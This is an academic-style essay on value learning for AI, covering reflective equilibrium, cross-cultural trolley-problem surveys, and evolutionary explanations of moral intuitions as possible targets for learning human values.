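# Modelling human ethical reasoning as a target for value learning: reflective equilibrium and evolved moral intuitions

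## What a value learner needs to know about human ethics

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, corrections and stated opinions, instead of receiving a finished list of goals from its designers. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. It also draws on ethics and moral psychology, because the system needs some account of what human values are, and much of the evidence consists of people's moral judgments. Moral philosophers already had a method for developing such judgments into a worked-out moral view. In this method, called reflective equilibrium, they adjust judgments and general principles to each other until they agree.

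One reason to have a system learn its goals is that they are hard to write down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discusses a proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and postures, and then have a powerful system maximise the happiness it recognises. The system's best plan would probably be to build vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, since the goal doesn't mention the figures' size or moral worth. If the designers forbid animatronics, the system moves to the nearest plan they have not forbidden, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of human brains. Soares compares this with recognising cats in video, where writing a formal criterion by hand is close to hopeless but a program can learn from labelled examples. A value learner could similarly learn from outcomes that people have labelled as good or bad. But labelled examples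 can also leave gaps, and if a training set rates happy people high and suffering people low but includes no happy-looking machines rated low, the animatronic figures score highest again.

Soares also points out that understanding what people want is different from acting on it. Humans know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. Even with a perfect account of human values, designers would still have to build in the motivation to act on it.

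### Why the target needs a definition

*What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts value learning with imitation. A system that imitates people can at best match them, and its designers can check it against what people did. Ambitious value learning aims at a function that captures what humans care about, so that a system optimising it can do better than humans would. The designers cannot check such a system against human behaviour, because a departure from that behaviour could be an improvement or a mistake. To tell which, they need a value target, a statement of what the system should learn that is precise enough for the system to be right or wrong about it.

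Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, likewise argues that alignment in general needs a target set in advance. If any harmful result counts as proof that a system was misaligned, then "misaligned" only means that the system failed, and nobody can test for misalignment separately. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that time, but judging only by results would mean calling it misaligned if Transformers later did great harm. Großmann sees three obstacles to setting a target: deciding what it ought to be, finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and coping with values that change over time, partly under the influence of AI. He concludes that alignment is not well defined. That seems too strong for value learning.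 A project does need a definition, but it can adopt one, test a system against it, and leave the definition open to dispute.

Much of the research on value alignment does not say what it means by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, while 90 percent treated values as measurable and 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for them. The sample is biased towards that last result because the search started from four papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and collected work that cites them. The 79 percent figure is also uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found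 a similar problem with the term "value alignment", which some papers did not define and others defined in diverse and often shallow ways.

### Orderings and utility functions

Most technical work gives the target a mathematical form. The building block is preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as a comparison between options. All of an agent's comparisons over a set of options make up a preference ordering. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". A utility function u gives every outcome a number in such a way that

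A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).

A utility function assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It can therefore represent only a complete ordering, in which A ≽ B or B ≽ A holds for every pair. A ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared is a partial ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, people's everyday preferences are often incomplete, and people usually get by perfectly well. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) follows the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that human values have no common measure and so no complete ordering. If that is right, no utility function can capture all of them.

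An agent who knows exactly what each option leads to needs only a ranking of outcomes, from which it picks the highest one available. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes this case under the name of ordinal utility theory. For that agent, giving three outcomes utilities of 3, 2 and 1 leads to the same choices as giving them 100, 2 and 1. Under uncertainty, the choices can differ. Suppose the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. With the first set of utilities, the coin toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as the certain outcome. With the second set, it has an expected utility of 50.5 and is much the better option. A value learner that maximises expected utility therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. This matters to the field because Smart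 and colleagues found some form of utility maximisation in 87 percent of the papers they examined.

### The switch and the footbridge

Two cases from moral philosophy show the kind of evidence a value learner would have to work with. In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the man stands on a bridge above the track next to a large stranger. If he pushes the stranger off, the boxcar will hit the stranger and slow down, and the five will survive. Philosophers call these cases and their many variants trolley problems.

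Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented both cases to 70,000 website visitors, in ten languages and in random order. They added an intermediate case, the loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so the boxcar would still reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. Averaged over countries, 81 percent of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop and 51 percent on the footbridge. The ranking was the same in all 42 countries.

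The levels varied a good deal. Respondents in China and Japan endorsed sacrifice much less often than those in the United States, and acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. The sample was also far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. The common order is therefore much better supported than any single percentage, and 51 percent is a poor estimate of the share of people worldwide who accept pushing a stranger off a bridge.

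Every respondent answered all three questions, so if 81 percent in the average country would flip the switch and 51 percent would push, at least 30 percent would flip the switch but refuse to push. In both cases one person dies to save five, so a utility function that counts only deaths gives the same answer in both and misdescribes at least those 30 percent. Awad and colleagues mention two differences that people may be responding to. The stranger's death on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect, and the footbridge case also requires laying hands on someone.

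### How people judge and what is right

A survey can answer the descriptive question of how people judge, but it cannot by itself answer the normative question of what is right. Respondents to the trolley survey answered a normative question, "What should the man in blue do?", but the resulting percentages show only how they judged. Even if 90 percent had endorsed pushing, that alone would not make pushing right. This point goes back to David Hume, who noted that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done.

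Unlike a psychologist, a value learner has to do more than describe moral judgments, because it acts on what it has learned. Suppose a system has to handle a case like the footbridge and its only evidence is the survey. It could side with the narrow majority, defer to the person it serves, give more weight to confident answers, or refuse to choose. Each policy requires a decision about whose judgment should count and for how much, and the survey doesn't contain that information. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, object to human preferences as a target because some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Leaving those people out of the data may be sensible, but it is a moral decision.

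Spizzirri argues that the gap is also present in each individual choice. Someone who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to manipulate the system, and the recorded choice is the same in every case. He adds that no amount of further behavioural data can settle the matter, which is somewhat overstated. Explaining the options and asking again will often expose a misunderstanding, and choices made in private can expose conformity. But more data can't establish that a deep commitment should guide action and a whim should not. A common reply is to assume that each person has a utility function and to use the data only to estimate it. Spizzirri answers that this assumption hides the normative step, and on this he seems right.

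### Judgments, principles and reflective equilibrium

Ethicists have terms for the steps between a raw reaction and a defensible view. A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right or wrong which comes to mind without conscious inference, like the recoil many people feel at the thought of pushing the stranger. A considered judgment is one made when a person is informed, calm and has no personal stake in the answer. A principle is a general claim meant to account for judgments about many cases, such as "always act so that the fewest people die". Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, warns against equating intuitions with considered judgments, as critics of reflective equilibrium often do, because a considered judgment may well result from reasoning.

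Reflective equilibrium began in logic. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, asked what justifies the rules of deductive inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. When an inference seems valid but breaks an accepted rule, we either reject the inference or, if we are surer of it than of the rule, amend the rule. We keep correcting rules and inferences until the system is stable. Goodman thought nobody could ask for more justification than this.

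John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics in 1971 and named it reflective equilibrium. He wanted it to start from considered judgments, and set three conditions for them. The person must be able to decide correctly, which includes being reasonably well informed; must have the opportunity to do so, which fear or distress can take away; and must want to, which is doubtful if they stand to gain from a particular answer. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgments. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up during reflection but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. These conditions filter out some sources of distortion, but they don't restrict a judgment's content, and a person can meet all of them and still be badly wrong. The survey answers probably fall somewhere between considered and unconsidered judgments, because respondents had the facts in front of them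 and nothing to gain, but nobody asked them to think for long.

The trolley cases illustrate the procedure. If someone would flip the switch but would not push, the principle of minimising deaths fits her first judgment and contradicts her second, so she has to revise either the principle or the second judgment. She might keep both judgments and try a principle that fits them, such as that one may cause a death as a side effect of saving more people but may not use a death as the means. But in the loop case, where the worker's body stops the boxcar, she may find that, like most respondents, she would still divert it. She can then change her mind about the loop, argue that the death there is not really a means, or look for a principle about physical force instead.

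If she only smooths out irregularities until some principle matches the judgments she started with, she reaches what Rawls called a narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she would also have to weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, including psychological explanations of why pushing feels so different from flipping a switch. She might end up giving up any of her initial judgments. Taken literally, the wide version requires her to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, which Rawls doubted anyone could do. It also doesn't specify which conflict to settle first or how to trade fit against simplicity, so anyone who wants to write the method as an algorithm has to decide both.

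### Two candidate targets

A value learner could aim at people's current moral intuitions, or at the judgments and principles they would hold after reflection. Both differ from the targets an engineer might think of first. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose distinctions Großmann also uses, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for AI alignment. A system that follows instructions does what someone tells it to do, even if that is unwise. One that follows preferences serves what people's choices reveal, or what they would choose if they were rational and informed. A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it, and can include immoral acts such as stealing. Values, in Gabriel's sense, concern what the system morally ought to do, according to an individual or a society.

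Present intuitions and reflective equilibrium are both candidates for that last category. Intuitions are easily confused with preferences because researchers tend to collect them as choices between two options, and a record of those choices does not show whether the person was making a moral judgment or stating a taste. The outcome of reflection resembles informed preference, but reflection may revise a person's ends as well as correct mistakes about how to reach them.

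Present intuitions have the advantage that they exist and researchers can measure them. The trolley answers ranked the same way in all 42 countries, which suggests that some intuitions are also widely shared. But intuitions shift with things that people themselves regard as irrelevant. Knight cites an experiment in which even professional philosophers' judgments depended on the order and wording of the cases. Awad and colleagues randomised the order, which evens out order effects in an average but is little help to a system that has to learn what one particular person thinks about the footbridge case.

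One advantage of using the outcome of reflection is that it corrects people by standards they accept. A person who gives up a judgment because it rested on a false belief, or clashed with something she holds more firmly, has not had anyone else's morality imposed on her. But reflection may not always correct people, since neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effects in the experiment with the philosophers. The main difficulty is that there may be no single outcome. Rawls allowed that a person's starting point and the course of her reflection might affect where she ends up, and two people may settle on conflicting principles. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, replies that two equilibria can be equally justified, but a machine on the footbridge would still have to choose whether to push. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that an AI should act on what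 humanity would want after learning more and reflecting longer. It deals with the difficulty by counting only the wishes that agree, so it depends on how much agreement reflection would produce.

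## How evolution explains moral intuitions

Natural selection spreads genes whose carriers leave more surviving offspring. A gene that led its carrier to help others and leave fewer offspring itself should therefore die out, yet people share food, keep promises and condemn those who don't. Biologists have found several conditions under which genes for helping can spread, and each could explain a different group of moral intuitions. If these explanations are right, a value learner could use them to predict people's judgments about cases nobody has been asked about yet.

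Evolutionary accounts of morality don't assume that anyone thinks about genes. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) distinguish why humans have a morality, which concerns its effects on survival and reproduction, from how people arrive at moral judgments. For example, a mother may care for her child purely for the child's sake, even if natural selection explains why mothers care. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral judgment's evolved origin counts against it.

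### Helping relatives

Relatives share genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the copies that relatives carry. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that it spreads when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene through common descent. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0 for adopted siblings. Suppose that helping costs the helper one surviving child on average and gives the recipient three. For a full sibling rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost, so the gene spreads. For a half-sibling rb is only 0.75, and the gene declines.

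This process, kin selection, would explain the intuition that people owe more to their families than to strangers. Baumard and colleagues doubt that it explains morality as such, because they take morality to imply impartiality, while parental love leads people to favour their own children at the expense of others. But they grant that people often moralise family ties. Someone who thinks it wrong to neglect her own child for the sake of a stranger's is making a moral judgment, even though it is partial. A value learner would have to account for such judgments too.

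### Recognising siblings

Nobody can observe relatedness directly, so a disposition to favour kin has to rely on cues. In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together develop a sexual aversion to each other. Such children were usually siblings, and the aversion prevented inbreeding, which produces less healthy offspring. He thought that the same aversion led people to morally condemn incest between others.

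Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, tested this on 186 students in California, who ranked 19 acts from least to most wrong, including consensual sex and marriage between a brother and sister. Among the 112 students with an opposite-sex sibling, those who had lived with that sibling longer ranked sibling incest as more wrong (a correlation of 0.29). Years spent with a same-sex sibling made no difference, which counts against the idea that stable or traditional families produce both long co-residence and strict views. Actual relatedness did not predict the ranking once the researchers controlled for co-residence, and neither did the parents' attitudes to sex.

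In *The architecture of human kin detection*, a larger project with more than 600 subjects, the same researchers (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) identified a second, stronger cue, which is seeing one's mother care for a newborn. Only the older of two siblings can have seen this for the other. As the researchers predicted, years of co-residence mattered only for people who lacked this cue. The longer those people had lived with a sibling, the more they helped the sibling and the more disgust they felt at the thought of sex with them. Older siblings who had seen their mother with the newborn were high on both measures, however long they had lived together. The researchers infer that the mind keeps a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person and uses it to regulate both helping and attraction.

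The evidence is stronger for helping than for moral judgment. The two main analyses of helping covered 185 and 128 cases, compared with 47 and 30 for moral judgments. The interaction between the two cues was not statistically significant for moral judgments. In the 2003 study, co-residence accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation in how wrong students thought sibling incest was. This finding helps explain why some people condemn incest more strongly than others, but not why people condemn it at all.

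### Returning favours

Kin selection can't explain obligations between unrelated people. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping an unrelated person can benefit the helper if that person returns the help. Suppose two individuals meet repeatedly, and at each meeting either can help the other, losing c so that the other gains b. After each meeting, they meet again with probability w. One plays tit-for-tat, helping at the first meeting and then doing whatever the other did last time.

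If the other always helps, they gain b − c at each meeting. The expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − w), so the total is (b − c)/(1 − w). If the other never helps, they gain b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better policy when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

Suppose helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the partner 5. Helping then does better than cheating only if the chance of meeting again is above 0.4. At 0.5, the pair meets twice on average, and helping earns 6 points while cheating earns 5. At 0.2, helping earns only 3.75 points, and cheating still earns 5.

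*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that reciprocity should lead people to approve of trust, gratitude, returning favours, making amends and taking revenge. This theory also implies that cooperation should fail between people who will never meet again. But in experiments, most people respect others' interests even when acting anonymously and with nothing to gain.

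### Choosing partners and dividing the gains

Reciprocity also does not determine how partners should divide what they produce. If two people can work only with each other, almost any share is better than no cooperation, so a very unequal division can last. Baumard and colleagues argue that fairness evolved because people could leave for other partners. Suppose one person puts three days into a fishing trip, another puts in one day, and they catch eight fish. If they split the catch equally, the first gets about 1.3 fish per day of work and the second gets 4. The first would do better to refuse and take the one-day role in three other trips. Neither has a reason to leave only if they split the catch six and two, which gives both two fish per day. By the same reasoning, a more skilled person should receive more, because she would also produce more in other ventures.

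This depends on ancestral humans having had real alternatives, and there is some anthropological evidence that they did. Among the Chenchu, a hunter-gatherer people, a man could usually choose between two or three other groups, but if he had a reputation for antisocial behaviour, none of them might accept him for long.

The theory accounts well for the intuition that rewards should match contributions, but less well for other ideas of fairness. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, objects that people often set merit aside to help those in need. In a comment on Curry and colleagues' work, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought a three-to-one split fairer, while the player who did less preferred equal shares. Both appealed to a recognisable principle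 of fairness, and each chose the one that gave them a larger share.

### Reputation and punishment

A good reputation is valuable when people choose their partners, but Baumard and colleagues argue that faking one is risky. Someone who behaves well only when observed will eventually misjudge whether anyone is watching, and gossip will spread the news. People also look for signs of motive. In one experiment, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought less of an administrator who hesitated, even one who chose the boy. When the choice was between two boys' lives, they preferred an administrator who took a long time. Baumard and colleagues conclude that having real moral motives may be the most efficient way to look like a good partner, in which case people who cooperate anonymously are not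 miscalculating.

Leaving a bad partner is different from punishing one, since the person who leaves need not care what happens to the other. But people also punish, often when doing so harms them. The economist Herbert Gintis, in another comment on the 60-society study, suggests that hunting weapons made punishment much easier, because any man could now kill any other who was asleep. People also have intuitions about proportionate punishment, such as that a year in jail is too much for stealing an apple and too little for murder. Societies differ widely over who may punish. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate and 38 regarded it as a duty.

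### Cooperation in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues carried out the most ambitious cross-cultural test. According to their theory, morality-as-cooperation, morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The researchers used an archive of ethnographies to study 60 societies from six world regions, a sample that other anthropologists had chosen to limit the societies' influence on one another. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and coded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

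Of the 962 moral evaluations of these behaviours in the paragraphs, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, where stealing openly could be admired as a show of dominance, though seven other passages described the Chuuk as respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies with a record of approval (of 60) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
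| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Reciprocating, including revenge | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 15% |

Many of the gaps behind the low figures probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven values on record. The low figures therefore don't show that the other societies disapproved or were indifferent. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists missing data of this kind and unrepresentative sampling among the known biases of studies that code ethnographic archives. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies, using software to read the texts, and again found most of the seven values in most societies. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was an accident of the smaller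 sample, but the texts came from the same archive, so any bias in what ethnographers recorded remains.

The near-perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. The coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and "bravery" is already a word of praise, so an ethnographer describing a society that disapproved of risk-taking might have written "recklessness" instead. Two of the authors coded all the paragraphs, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded only the 1,426 that the first two had found relevant. Before the coders discussed their differences, agreement between the two sets of codes was moderate overall and poor for dividing resources. The categories are also so broad that a society can count as respecting property whether or not it permits slavery. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own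 what, and that in some of them people could own each other.

### Which goods come first

Even if people everywhere approved of all seven behaviours, they could still disagree about what to do when two of them conflict. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present, and could not measure how strongly people held it. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group and others the reverse, and some imposed an overwhelming duty of revenge while others put the group's solidarity above it. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the study, gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi could both accept all seven values, but Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father.

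This is a serious gap for a value learner, because most hard choices involve such conflicts. Morality-as-cooperation does predict that people will give more weight to the kinds of cooperation that benefit them more, so duties to strangers should matter more where people often deal with strangers. The study could not test this prediction.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. The best-known alternative, moral foundations theory, originally proposed five universal concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Decoding morality across cultures*). According to *Separate and unequal*, the current version has six because it divides fairness into equality and proportionality. Curry and colleagues object that the theory has no separate place for family, reciprocity, bravery or property, and that its proponents did not derive their list from a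 theory of cooperation. Curry and colleagues' own list leaves out purity. The psychologist Paul Bloom replies that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and that outrage at a man who has sex with a pig has little to do with his being a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues answer that people moralise disgust only when it helps to solve a cooperative problem, such as the spread of disease from corpses. That may be right for corpses, but they concede that their theory has yet to explain much of sexual morality.

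Smith and Kurzban raise the trolley problem as a counterexample. They argue that saving five lives at the cost of one looks like the more cooperative outcome, yet people judge it impermissible. This is overstated, since most respondents in the 42-country survey endorsed flipping the switch. The objection is stronger for the footbridge version, where respondents were almost evenly split. Partner choice may explain the footbridge responses better. Baumard and colleagues point out that someone willing to sacrifice his partners for the greater good might impress a utilitarian, but is not what people look for in a partner.

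### Culture and general learning

Many social scientists think that people acquire their moral views mainly from the surrounding culture. On this account, norms evolve because people copy some more than others, and a norm can spread without benefiting anyone's genes. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, propose two mechanisms by which people come to value something for its own sake. One is association with an innate reward or punishment. In one experiment, rats learned to associate a visual cue with food, and the experimenters then made the food repellent to them. The rats still repeatedly pressed a lever that produced only the cue. The other mechanism is imitation. Young children were indifferent to plastic discs until they saw other children receiving them, and then worked harder to get them. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that medieval French serfs, whose lords punished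 disobedience, could have come to value obedience itself in similar ways. When a society changes, new experiences would produce new values, and imitation would slow the change. The account explains variation between societies more easily than a fixed list of evolved intuitions does, but experiments with rats and plastic discs are weak evidence about how people form moral convictions.

Proponents of shard theory, an account of values from AI alignment research, raise a related objection to the idea that genes specify detailed values. They hold that human values come from a general learning process steered by simple reward signals. Genes can make sugar taste good, but each brain forms its concept of a cheat or a promise through its own experience, and the genome cannot encode where in the brain that concept will end up. It is therefore hard to see how genes could attach a value to it directly.

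Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the mind has many specialised programs, "perhaps thousands", with built-in concepts such as kin, cheater and free-rider. They regard culture and learning as products of these programs rather than rival explanations.

Kin detection is a useful test case for this dispute. Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not learn which cues indicate relatedness, because it would first have to know who its relatives were. This is a good argument against learning without any built-in guidance, but shard theorists already accept that evolution supplies some guidance. A rule that lowers attraction to childhood companions also needs no innate concept of a sibling. The experiments support an inborn sensitivity to a few cues, which is a much weaker claim than that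 thousands of concepts are inborn.

### Whether the explanations can be tested

A common complaint about evolutionary psychology is that its hypotheses are easier to invent than to test. *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (Nettle and Scott-Phillips, 2023) defends evolutionary approaches but gives an example of a weak hypothesis, that people in rich countries become obese because sugar and fat were scarce in ancestral environments, so humans never evolved a mechanism to limit their appetite for them. But humans do have mechanisms that regulate sugar intake, and obesity in the West mainly affects the poor rather than the people with the most freedom to eat what they like.

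Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe evolutionary psychology as a framework for generating theories, in which researchers can defend incompatible hypotheses about the same behaviour. Evidence can therefore count against one hypothesis without refuting the framework, and each hypothesis has to be judged by its own predictions. Kin detection does well by this standard, because few people would have guessed without the theory that years of living together would stop mattering to someone who had seen their mother with the newborn. Morality-as-cooperation is harder to refute, because it is compatible with people condemning a cooperative act that interferes with some larger form of cooperation. Curry and colleagues explained the Chuuk thieves in much this way, arguing that dominance overrode property.

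### When the environment changes

An evolved disposition can stop serving its function when the environment changes, which biologists call mismatch. Growing up in the same household was a good sign of relatedness for ancestral foragers, but it misleads when a household contains adopted children or stepchildren. For thirteen students in the 2003 study, all opposite-sex siblings were step or adoptive. The longer these students had lived with them, the more wrong they thought sibling incest was (a correlation of 0.61), even though they knew they were not related. Thirteen people is a very small sample, but marriage records from Taiwan are consistent with this result. Some families there adopted a girl in infancy to become their son's wife, and these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples.

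Co-residence is still a useful cue to relatedness. Among the Californian students, the two had a correlation of 0.71. The mismatch occurs in particular households, so a model of incest judgments would go wrong mainly about stepfamilies, adoptees and siblings who grew up apart.

### Using the explanations in a model

Evolutionary explanations of moral intuitions can help a modeller choose which features of a case to include, even if the modeller rejects some researchers' proposal to define human values by evolved intuitions. A shared childhood may predict judgments about duties between siblings better than genetic relatedness or even the person's beliefs about relatedness. A model of judgments about dividing goods needs to represent each person's contribution and need, and probably which side of the bargain the person judging is on. A model of judgments about harmful acts should include what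 the act reveals about the person who does it, which a count of deaths leaves out.

The explanations also suggest how judgments would vary. In the 42-country survey, acceptance of sacrifice rose with relational mobility, the ease of changing one's relationships. Partner choice may explain this, because looking like someone who would sacrifice a partner is less damaging when other partners are easy to find. But relational mobility also correlates with other differences between countries, so a modeller should treat this explanation as a hypothesis to test on individuals.

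Predictions should be least reliable where cues that usually occur together no longer do, as in stepfamilies, or where a case has no close counterpart in our ancestors' lives, such as a policy that affects millions of strangers. People's answers in these cases will probably depend more on wording and local norms. None of the theories specifies how to weigh one consideration against another, so a value learner would have to estimate the weights from people's judgments.

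## Proposals to define human values by evolved intuitions

Some AI researchers propose that evolved dispositions are what "human values" means, or at least the core of it. On this view, a value learner should aim at those dispositions, not just use evolution to help predict people's judgments. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, has made the most direct proposal. Earlier proposals by Kaj Sotala, by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, and by Steven Byrnes also started from biology, but each would have an AI system learn something different.

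### Dearnaley's definition

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley (2025) imagines AI systems that are already aligned well enough to want to learn human values, and that ask what "human values" means. He finds the usual answer, coherent extrapolated volition, too loose because nobody knows whether the extrapolation would converge on a single result. He would prefer a definition from an existing science that also explains why people value what they do and when they are mistaken.

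Dearnaley defines human values as the evolved preferences about outcomes that humans have as a social species. These include a liking for flowers, parks and mild weather, and for honesty and fairness. Some serve the reproductive success of a person and their relatives, and could make someone want all the money in every bank vault in town. Others, such as fairness, are compromises that let people live together, and they are why that person isn't entitled to the money. Dearnaley infers from fairness that every member of society counts about equally, and that in a global economy this means every human and, to some extent, pet dogs and cats.

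He thinks much of evolutionary psychology consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses" and expects AI systems to do most of the remaining research needed to describe these adaptations. His definition only specifies what that research is about. It is legitimate to define a target before anyone can describe it in detail, just as people could define the distance to the Sun long before they could measure it well.

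Evolved intuitions also leave many choices open. Dearnaley thinks they give only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes. Human extinction ranks near the bottom, but many trade-offs between individual rights and group cohesion have no fixed ranking. An aligned AI could have any utility function consistent with that ordering. Some adaptations might depend on circumstances. If people who grew up in dangerous times consistently cared more about cohesion, that tendency could itself be an adaptation, and the definition would include it.

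The definition has a weakness: it excludes values that people learn. If culture shapes which values people acquire, as Rigoli and Lennon propose, those values are not adaptations, even though the ability to learn them may be. The definition might even exclude compassion. Beren Millidge has argued that feeling other people's emotions as one's own did not have to evolve for its social benefit, because it follows from how brains learn about rewards. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. But if Millidge is right, few people would conclude that compassion is not a human value.

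### Sugar and other mistakes

Dearnaley attributes errors in evolved intuitions to a mismatch between the environment people evolved in and the one they live in now. His example is the taste for sugar and fat, which suited foragers but now contributes to diabetes and heart attacks. An AI could let people eat what they like, or follow the values they would have if they had fully evolved for their present environment. It could also look for a compromise, or develop better versions of the weight-loss drug Ozempic to remove the conflict.

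Dearnaley acknowledges that evolutionary psychology doesn't determine which of these options is right, so he looks at what societies do. When little is at stake they leave people alone, and as the stakes rise they add warning labels, nudges and social pressure. Most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. He concludes that an AI should turn to reflection only when an evolved value has become significantly harmful and there is no easy fix. It should then discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved". He suggests that even then it should perhaps extrapolate only a certain distance.

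"Maladaptive" can mean harmful to a person's reproductive success or bad for them by their own standards. The sugar example obscures this ambiguity because overeating can be both. Contraception often reduces reproductive success, but most people who use it would not call it a mistake. An AI that corrected whatever reduced reproductive success would override their wishes. If it corrected only what people themselves regret, their own judgment would determine what counts as a mistake, and evolutionary theory would only help identify possible mistakes. Dearnaley would probably choose the second option, since he appeals to what most people want.

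### Moral weight for AI systems

Dearnaley also argues that well-aligned AI systems should have no moral weight. In his view, giving others moral weight is an evolved strategy for cooperating with beings whose goals we cannot design, whereas engineers could in principle build an AI that cares only about human well-being and would decline moral weight if offered it. He therefore calls extending moral weight to constructed systems a category error, and a dangerous one, since people might give rights and power to a system that is not yet fully aligned. An uploaded human mind would still have moral weight, because evolution produced its motives.

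One commenter disputed this claim, arguing that a sentient being's suffering matters whatever its origin. The commenter added that caring about it need not mean accepting a serious risk, because people could store a dangerous system's state until they could deal with it safely. Dearnaley did not object to storage. He also said that it might be sensible to give moral weight to poorly aligned systems that behave like humans and are no more capable than humans.

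The claim doesn't follow from his definition of human values. He admits that present intuitions conflict with it, and appeals to the intuitions of hypothetical humans who had evolved alongside aligned AI. Someone could accept the definition and still think that a machine's suffering would matter.

### Values as learned concepts

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, looks for values in the individual mind. He objects to equating them with preferences, because a preference records only which option a person picks, not why. In one test of self-control, children receive the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats instead of the one with two, even though they understand the rule. A model based only on their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

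His alternative comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain rewards. Animals can't observe their own lifetime reproductive success, so evolution favours rewards that stand in for it. Let h be the life history of an agent with reward function r, and F(h) its reproductive success. The best reward function from evolution's point of view is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

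where E is the average over the environments the agent might live in. The value of a situation, by contrast, is the reward the agent can expect from there on. Someone who was assaulted on a particular street may come to dread the street itself, because learning spreads the bad feeling to whatever preceded the harm. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person has received rewards, and which the person now values for their own sake. The feelings attached to these concepts would encode at least part of the brain's value function.

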